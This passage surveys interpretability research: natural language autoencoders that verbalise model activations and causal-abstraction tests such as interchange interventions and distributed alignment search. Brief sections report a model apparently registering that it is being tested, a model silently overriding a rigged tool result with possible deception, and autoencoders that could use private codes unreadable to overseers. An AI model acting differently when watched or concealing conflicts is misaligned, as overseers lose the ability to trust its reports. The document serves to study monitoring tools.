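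Training was unstable when both models began as plain copies of the target. The verbaliser had never received a later-layer activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and briefly summarises what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to what it learned in the warm start.

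### Why the text can be unreadable or false

The loss compares two vectors, so it doesn't reward text for being true or readable. Denamganaï (2026) proves this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* with a relabelling argument. If the verbaliser replaces every text with another according to a fixed code, and the reconstructor reverses the code before reading, the reconstructions and the score stay the same, but a person might now read "banana" where they used to read "Texas". A high score therefore can't rule out that the verbaliser and reconstructor are using a private code.

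Something like this happened in early experiments without the warm start, when some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code. The FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor, although translation would have removed a code based on particular English words.

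Readable text can still be false, and the warm start has a lot of influence on how false it is. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had instructions to make false. Another Claude model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text:

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
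|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, though one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful.

A likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the snippet correctly. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the score may therefore come from identifying the current word and the words right around it. If so, the score is weak evidence for the more interesting claims elsewhere in the description.

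Training does remove text that wastes space. In another run, every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false claim can remain if it helps the reconstructor or doesn't hinder it.

### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on "rabbit" before writing the second line. The NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit many times.

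The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation's length. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half because some lines were odd, such as one ending in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

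A vector half as long as the activation is a large change. A gentler test replaces the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, scaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The NLA for Opus may have been applied to the wrong layer.

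The vector might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, because the edited text contained that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit reversed the stated reward without telling the model to choose odd numbers. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

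### Replies in the wrong language

The best evidence for NLAs comes from Anthropic's early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, even before the user mentioned vodka, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

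The pattern held in all five conversations checked, each with a different language. The descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later switch to and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. If the verbaliser merely tended to invent foreign speakers, it would have named the wrong languages too.

The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to look for a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. An oracle would have been less useful here because nobody had a reason to ask it whether the user was Russian. The researchers got their hypothesis from the NLA and confirmed it in the training data, but they don't report a retraining experiment to show that these examples caused the behaviour.

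### How often the claims are false

NLAs also invent things. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows one that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the input. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the shares that were correct for Opus 4.6:

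| Kind of claim | Correct |
|---|---|
| Theme, such as "Korean historical records" | 64% |
| Named person, place or thing | 28% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA might name a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training.

The reconstructor is only slightly useful for finding the false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise distinguishes the reconstruction score from the truth of individual claims. It tests the claims on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so researchers know exactly what each activation should contain.

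All these figures concern claims about the input. Nobody has an equivalent list of facts about a model's reasoning, so the error rate for claims such as "the model plans to end with a rabbit" is unknown.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction doesn't support a description's claims about what an activation does. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words found with the activation, such as "sorry", and then explains that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the explanation, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, wouldn't lower the score much. A description can therefore score well by identifying the activation, even if its explanation of what the activation does is false.

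In the editing experiments, changing the words changed what the model did, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that "mouse" picks out a different region of activation space from "rabbit". They argue that steering, not the reconstruction score, tested the state's role. They add that the even-number result shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

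This reply seems right, though the experiments do show that at least some words in a description correspond to directions that affect behaviour. But both edits changed the content of the state (which animal, or reward versus penalty), and neither changed a claim about the state's role, for example from "plans to write rabbit" to "remembers reading rabbit". The experiment in which researchers deleted single claims has the same limitation, because all of those claims were about the input.

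There is also good evidence that NLAs can identify content in unfamiliar vectors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king − man + woman". The NLAs for four open models mentioned the expected fourth word in 80–87% of descriptions and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They had been trained only on ordinary activations, so they couldn't have memorised these combinations. This result doesn't address the objection about roles.

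The distinction matters most for tests of a model's safety. On a well-known set of coding problems, NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested 26% of the time, compared with under 1% in real conversations. The measure also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. Safety testers need to know whether such a state changes the model's behavior, and it could be present without doing so.

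### Can a reader tell true accounts from false ones?

Denamganaï approaches the problem through emergent communication, the study of how agents develop a shared language by playing games. In NLA training, a speaker describes one activation and a listener tries to rebuild it. Someone overseeing a model plays a different game, in which the listener has to choose between a true account and similar false ones. Denamganaï predicted that the text would be bad at ruling out the false accounts, because training never requires it to rule anything out.

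To test the prediction, he used short true accounts of conversations and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims altered, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". A language model then ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. Its score is the share of false accounts that it ranked below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. Because wording alone can give the answer away, he also measured a floor by supplying the description of an unrelated conversation:

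gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was about 25%. When the same judge read the conversation instead of the descriptions, the gain was 92–100%. The judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, so the descriptions identify the right conversation but lose most of the details.

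The NLA may not have caused all of this loss. Each description covered a single activation near the end of a conversation, and one activation need not hold every earlier detail. A general-purpose linear probe on the same activations also did poorly against the altered accounts.

A further experiment deals with this objection. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and Denamganaï reran each question without the hint to learn whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little about its influence. Both target models are small, however, and their NLAs may be worse than the one for Opus 4.6.

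### When more training makes descriptions less useful

If reconstruction and usefulness are different, improving one could harm the other. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several measures of usefulness while training NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Some of their tests cover facts that the model seems to register but can't report well, such as when a book was written or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of the text than from the text itself. The descriptions can evidently reveal information that is hard to get by asking the model.

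All the measures improved during the first 100 steps. After that they diverged:

| What the descriptions had to reveal | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Secret word in a Taboo model | Mostly kept improving |
| Concept that researchers had added by steering | Mostly kept improving |
| Whether a hint caused a wrong answer | No further improvement |
| Age group of a blog's author | No further improvement |
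| Period in which a book was written | Declined |
| Method behind an answer to a maths problem | Declined |

Reconstruction kept improving while the last two measures fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that facts that improve reconstruction more replaced facts useful to an auditor. This is plausible because a description has limited space. A book's period may barely affect the vector, while an exact quotation of the latest words affects it a lot.

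For the hints, they suggest the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result counts against this as a general explanation, but he used a different model and different hints.

To reduce false claims directly, they also added 50 training steps in which a language model judge rewarded claims supported by the text and penalised claims contradicted by it. Accuracy rose substantially with little harm to the other measures, except that detection of steered concepts weakened. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims about the text, so the method does not directly encourage true claims about the model's reasoning.

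### How to read a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. In their tests, claims that also appeared at earlier positions were more likely to be true. For oracles, Bauer and colleagues compare repeated answers to the same question. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

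A repeated theme can mislead if the verbaliser tends to make the same claim, so it helps to run the NLA on comparable texts where the theme shouldn't appear. The language-switching study did this in effect by counting mentions of other languages. The absence of a theme is even weaker evidence. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions of nearby tokens didn't mention this.

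A theme that passes these checks still needs to be confirmed by a method that doesn't rely on the verbaliser. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the tool's result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph then showed features for "ends with 91" outweighing those for "ends in 92", which supports the claim about the earlier calculation but doesn't settle whether the model meant to deceive.

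Šekrst and Geld propose a stricter use of the reconstructor to test claims about what a state does. A researcher edits the clause that makes the claim and compares the reconstructions from the original and edited text. If they are the same, the reconstruction score gives the clause no support. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

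## Testing a high-level description by intervention

If an internal state holds the sum of two numbers, replacing it with the state for a different sum should change the network's answer by a predictable amount. Causal abstraction is a general theory of such tests. A researcher writes the proposed description as a high-level model, a small program with named variables, and pairs each variable with some part of the network. An alignment map, τ, translates the states of that part into values of the variable. The high-level model describes the network correctly if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

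τ(network after intervention i) = high-level model after intervention ω(i)

Here ω(i) is the change to the high-level model that corresponds to i. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) expresses ablation, patching, steering and circuit analysis in these terms. It also points out that the theory suits neural networks better than it suits the weather or an economy, because researchers can measure and change every low-level variable in a network exactly.

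### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might compute x + y and then add z, or compute y + z and then add x. Both procedures always give the right total, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the state at some location L holds the intermediate sum. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs:

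1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and save the state at L.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the state at L with the saved one and let the network finish.
3. Make the same replacement in each high-level model and compare the outputs.

Without the patch, the network outputs 6. If L holds x + y, the patch brings in 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the base's z, and the output is 12. If L holds y + z, the patch brings in 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds the base's x, and the output is 13. An output of 16 would mean that L holds the full sum, and 6 would suggest that it holds nothing the network uses.

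The researcher doesn't have to write out the alignment map. The pattern of numbers in L came from an input where x + y is 9, so it should represent 9 whatever the numbers are. A patched output of 12 also shows that the network isn't using any copy of z that a probe might read from L.

A single pair is still weak evidence. An output of 13 also fits a third hypothesis, that L holds x + z, because 4 + 7 + 2 = 13. Both x and y rise by 3 from base to source, so this pair can't distinguish a state that carries x from one that carries y.

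### Accuracy over many pairs

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the patched network and the patched high-level model give the same output. Here are four pairs with invented results:

| Base | Source | Prediction if L holds x + y | Prediction if L holds y + z | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
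| (2, 2, 2) | (5, 1, 3) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| (6, 1, 4) | (2, 3, 9) | 9 | 18 | 11 |

The accuracy is 75% for x + y and 25% for y + z. On the last pair the network gave 11, its unpatched answer, so neither hypothesis explains that result.

The second pair, which Geiger and Lu's paper uses as its example, raises the scores of both hypotheses, so it doesn't help choose between them. The two hypotheses agree whenever x and z change by the same amount. With random whole numbers from 1 to 10, this happens in 6.7% of pairs, so a network that always computes x + y would still score 6.7% on the wrong hypothesis. On a test set of only such pairs, it would score 100% on both.

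Pairs in which x + y is the same for base and source are also weak tests, because the x + y hypothesis predicts no change and a location that the network ignores would pass. For a yes-or-no variable, about half of all random pairs can have this problem. Researchers therefore need pairs on which the rival hypotheses make different predictions, and a baseline to compare the accuracy with.

### Finding where the network stores a variable

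So far L has been a whole state, but one activation can hold several variables. Suppose an activation has two numbers and stores x + y along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and z along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). The base (1, 2, 3) then has the activation (−0.6, 4.2), and the source (4, 5, 7) has (−0.2, 11.4). Copying the whole activation from the source gives a total of 16. Copying only the first number gives about 5.9, and copying only the second gives about 16.1. Replacing only x + y should give 9 + 3 = 12. A researcher who tried each coordinate separately would never see that total, and might conclude that the network doesn't compute x + y.

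Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right direction by learning a rotation of activation space. After the rotation, the variable occupies a few coordinates that the researcher can swap as if they were separate units. If R contains k perpendicular directions of length 1 as its rows, the patched activation is

h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

In the example, R is (0.6, 0.8). The value along R is 3 in the base activation and 9 in the source activation, so the method adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation and gets (3, 9). This new activation encodes 9 for x + y and still encodes 3 for z, for a total of 12. Training adjusts R to make the patched network's outputs match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

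*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments on two small tasks, judging whether objects are equal and judging whether one word entails another. But the representation of entailment consisted of representations of the individual words. So even a perfect score doesn't show that the network represents the variable as an indivisible unit.

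### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, such as $2.00 and $7.00, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four high-level models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

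| Variable that the network is supposed to compute | Best accuracy | Approximate baseline with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In a test of the lower limit, the base price is $1.00, which is below that limit, so the right answer is no. The researchers copy in the lower-limit variable from a source whose price is above its own lower limit. Since $1.00 is also below the base's upper limit of $7.00, the answer should change to yes.

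The results suggest that Alpaca checks the price against each limit separately. The score for the midpoint was 0.70, only slightly better than a random rotation achieves. The successful alignments also worked on new prompts. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.83 when irrelevant text was added before the instruction, or when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

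As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. The search reached up to 69% accuracy, close to the 66% they would get by always predicting the most common answer. They even found directions that moved the output between "dog" and "give". But the alignment scored 0% on every test with changed prompts. A search through thousands of dimensions can evidently find directions that change the output even in a network that has learned nothing, so the tests on new prompts are essential.

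### Ablation and causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention is one of several ways to test the same claim. Barez and colleagues recommend combining it with tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The table applies these to the hypothesis that L holds x + y, together with causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022:

| Test | What the researcher does | Expected result |
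|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate L | The totals become wrong |
| Sufficiency | Replace everything outside the proposed circuit with reference activations | The totals stay right |
| Interchange | Copy L from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) | The output is 12 |
| Causal scrubbing | Copy L from (2, 1, 9) into (1, 2, 3), and randomise whatever the hypothesis calls irrelevant | The output is still 6 |
| Specificity | Make the same change during other tasks | Other behaviour stays the same |

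Ordinary ablation mainly measures how much performance falls. Ablating L would make the totals wrong whether L held x + y, y + z or x alone, so the test shows that L matters but not what it represents. Barez and colleagues advise repeating necessity and sufficiency tests on random sets of components of the same size, since removing enough of a network will damage almost any behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a clear result doesn't show that the researcher has found the only circuit involved.

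Causal scrubbing makes substitutions that should not change the output if the hypothesis is true. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calls these "behavior-preserving resampling interventions". Suppose the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces L's state with its state from (2, 1, 9). Since x + y is 3 for both inputs, the output should stay at 6 if L holds only x + y. If L held y + z instead, the output would be 1 + 1 + 9 = 11. The researcher also replaces the states of everything the hypothesis leaves out with states from random inputs. An explanation that omits an important component will then fail, whereas an interchange test of L alone might never alter that component.

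In other respects causal scrubbing is more lenient. A hypothesis that L holds x, y and z in full permits substitutions only from identical inputs, so it passes without explaining anything. Scrubbing also usually compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, while interchange accuracy scores each pair as a match or a miss. Each method can accept explanations that the other rejects. Both check only the final output, so a high-level model can pass even if it includes steps that the network doesn't perform, as long as those steps never affect the output.

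### Descriptions that hold only for some inputs

In practice, descriptions rarely reach 100% interchange accuracy. The theory allows for this by replacing exact equality with a measure of similarity, averaged over a chosen set of interventions. Interchange accuracy is the simplest case, in which two outputs either match or don't. But an accuracy of 70% could mean that the description is right for most inputs, or that it is wrong and happens to predict many of the network's outputs.

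The three-number task illustrates the problem in a real network. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, finetuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested each layer with DAS. Up to layer 4, they could locate x, y and z as separate variables. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In the layers between, x + y scored better than the other partial sums, probably because a transformer can use x when it processes y, but not z, which comes later. But no partial sum was fully accurate, and the transitions between stages seemed gradual.

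The trivial hypothesis that the state holds x + y + z scored 100% at every layer. It requires only that the part of the state the researchers copied be enough to determine the answer. In the running example, it would predict 16 even at an early layer that still holds the three numbers separately.

Pîslar and colleagues combine several high-level models by assigning each input to the model that best describes how the network processes it. The combined model might describe the network as adding x and y first for some inputs, and y and z first for others. Inputs that fit neither description go to the trivial model. This creates a trade-off between faithfulness, measured by interchange accuracy, and strength, the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation. On a second task with 64 logical formulas, no single model reached perfect accuracy on more than half of the inputs, while two combinations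 reached it on 75% and 88%.

A combined model is more convincing if a simple rule determines which inputs each of its parts covers. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, looked for such a rule in a GPT-2 small model they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between tokens. The hypothesis that the state at one early position held the final answer scored 0.78. They then searched for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs passed the test in both directions. In nearly all of the inputs in this group, "A and B" was false, so the final answer was C.

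The state apparently tracked C, not the answer. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, a state that held only C would score 0.81 on the wrong hypothesis, very near the score Li and colleagues observed. The remaining inputs, where "A and B" was true, also formed a group with high accuracy, but high accuracy is easier to achieve there because the answer is always true. Classifiers could predict which group a new input belonged to, which suggests that the division wasn't an accident of the sample. Adding "A and B" as a variable and repeating the procedure eventually recovered the full formula.

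### Benchmarks for locating variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same variables. These include the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the continent of a city, and the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For the carried 1, the base might be 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. The source has no carry, so copying that variable into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. The city questions also test specificity. Half of them are about an attribute other than the continent, and for those, copying the continent should not change the answer.

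Each figure in the table is the accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows come from a later competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | Position of the right option | City's continent | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 68% | 62% | 45% |
| Selected SAE features | 65% | 72% | 55% |
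| Selected principal components | 74% | 74% | 56% |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 73% | 80% | 58% |
| DAS | 91% | 83% | 65% |
| DAS trained with a simple nonlinear function | not tested | 89% | 65% |
| DAS trained with a small neural network | 94% | 89% | not tested |

DAS has an advantage because it builds directions for the variable in question, while the methods above it can only select existing units. More surprisingly, SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", meaning the entries of any hidden vector, not the units inside an MLP.

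The carried 1 remains hard to find, with results at chance in Gemma 2 2B and only faint signs of success in Llama. A better method might still find the variable, perhaps in a nonlinear form, but Mueller and colleagues also consider that it may not exist in these models. That would fit Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate with the last digit instead of carrying. A low score can therefore be the correct result, but a benchmark built around an expected variable cannot reward it.

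The nonlinear versions improved on DAS for cities, but Arad and colleagues want further checks before concluding that these methods found variables the model uses. A flexible enough map, like a powerful enough probe, can itself compute the variable.

Newer methods need less help from the researcher. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions without labels, giving each region a centre and a few directions of local variation. On Gemma 2 2B, the centres alone scored 86% for a city's continent, 64% for its language and 59% for its country. DAS had reached 85%, 70% and 67% at its best layers, though on different test data. The model may thus encode a city's continent more by which region an activation falls in than by how far it lies along one direction.

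Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that interchange accuracy uses only the high-level model's output. They therefore ask the researcher only for a list of possible answers and a rule for how an intervention should move between them. For the position of the right option, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base takes the source's position. The method reads the source's position from the model's own probabilities, even when the model is wrong. With the same amount of data and training, it performed about as well as supervised alignment.

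This makes the test less work, but it also shows that a pass establishes little about the steps in between. How much work it saves depends on the variable. For the carried 1, the researcher has to list the totals with and without the carry, which requires solving the problem.

In the benchmark's separate track for circuits, a circuit can score well without matching the model. One of the track's scores compares a circuit's preference for the right answer with the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. Matching the model at every size would give 1, but the score has no upper limit. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) took first place with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that such circuits scored high mostly because they preferred the right answer more strongly than the model does. For explaining the model, the relevant measure is one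 that penalises differences in either direction. On such a measure, with a maximum of 12, the circuits from *Slaying the Hydra* scored 9.1 and those from *Matryoshka attribution* scored 1.0.

### How the test can mislead

A patch may create a state that the network would never produce on any input. Interchange interventions reduce this risk because the copied values come from a real input, but combining them with the rest of the base run's activations can still produce a new state. Suppose the adding network records x + y in one direction and, in another, whether that sum is greater than 5. Copying only the first direction from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) produces a state that records a sum of 9 but marks it as not greater than 5. The output might then differ from the predicted 12 even though the hypothesis is right, or it might be 12 because the unusual state activates a route that the network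 doesn't normally use.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about activations that interventions produce but that differ from the network's natural ones. With a linear alignment, researchers can at least compare the size of the change with the differences between natural activations. This comparison detects patches that are far too large, but it may miss patches of ordinary size that produce unusual combinations of activations.

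Backup components cause a different error. Suppose the network keeps a second copy of x + y and averages the two. Patching only L gives an average of (9 + 3)/2 = 6, and adding z gives 9. This matches neither original hypothesis, but it is the output we would get if L held x alone. Some backups become active only when the main component fails. In GPT-2 small, Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads that took over when they ablated the usual name movers, so removing an important head did less damage than expected.

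Testing components one at a time misses such interactions. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is one reason why measuring the exact effect of each connection didn't always produce the best circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* accounts for interactions when selecting components. In the adding network, the simplest remedy would be to patch both copies together, which should give 12, but the researcher first has to know that the second copy exists.

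Testing on too narrow a range of inputs can hide errors. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) trained DAS on grammatical constructions in Pythia 1B and found that the learned directions failed on sentences unlike the training set. Plain patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both kinds of sentence, so the DAS directions had probably captured peculiarities of the dataset. DAS doesn't always fail this way, since the alignments in Alpaca did transfer, but accuracy on held-out examples from the same templates wouldn't have distinguished the two cases.

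Researchers also often discard inputs that the model gets wrong, as the benchmark does. This separates failures of the model from failures of the explanation, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model when it makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered incorrectly. The account with two limits still reached an accuracy of 0.71, and the pattern across layers and positions resembled the original one, so Alpaca seems to use much the same mechanism when its answer is wrong.

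## Choosing among explanations that pass the tests

Intervention tests can rule out a wrong explanation, but several incompatible ones may survive. Suppose two researchers agree that a network adds three numbers but disagree about whether it computes x + y or y + z first. The two hypotheses predict different totals after patching, but patching can settle the disagreement only if the researchers restrict the alignment map. Otherwise, both hypotheses can get a perfect score on the same network.

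### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this claim. Distributed alignment search rotates an activation, swaps a variable's coordinates and rotates the result back. The theorem allows any reversible function in place of the rotation, however complicated, and makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to number all the inputs, as with finite texts.
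- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer on every input.

The proof builds the map much like a lookup table. If the base input (1, 2, 3) is numbered 1 and the source input (4, 5, 7) is numbered 2, a map can give them the coordinates (1, 1) and (2, 2), because their activations differ. The first coordinate stands for the variable and the second is a spare, but either is enough to identify the whole input. Patching the variable produces (2, 1), a pair that no real input has, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activation. A researcher who favours x + y picks an activation that makes the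 network output 12, and a researcher who favours y + z picks one that makes it output 13. Suitable activations never run out, because the pairs are countable and activations form a continuum.

The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an answer. Sutter and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable, and they prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption about different activations. But their argument requires unlimited numerical precision, which no computer has. A proof that a map exists also doesn't mean anyone could find it.

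They therefore trained reversible neural networks of various sizes to serve as some of the maps. In one task, a small network received four objects and had to output whether the first pair and the last pair were both matching or both mismatched. With rotations, the variable "the first two match" became much harder to locate in the third layer, which seems to show where the network uses it. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

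For one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable was a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof requires.

The other main task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the proposed variable was whether the giver is the first or the second person named. On Pythia language models with random weights, nonlinear maps scored 100%. They also worked, though less well, on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, but a patch apparently lets the map supply the right answer anyway.

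Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that the network stores in another form, but allowing every map lets them confirm any explanation. They have no agreed rule for how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. The same dispute arose earlier over probes and remained unresolved.

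### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Too many explanations can pass even without a powerful map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Here are two ways to compute it:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

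The formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, so the researchers ran every subnetwork separately and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 interpretations in all.

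They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from the two formulas and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

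Some of these explanations may be true at the same time. A network might compute "A or B" in some neurons and "A and not B" in others, with either route sufficient for the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. Underspecification requires stricter limits on what counts as an explanation, while overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as disabling one route to see whether the other still produces the answer.

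It is unclear how far the result applies to large models. Exclusive or has only four input combinations, so the tests have few chances to separate hypotheses. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four. A language model uses its neurons for far more purposes, which may rule out more explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale.

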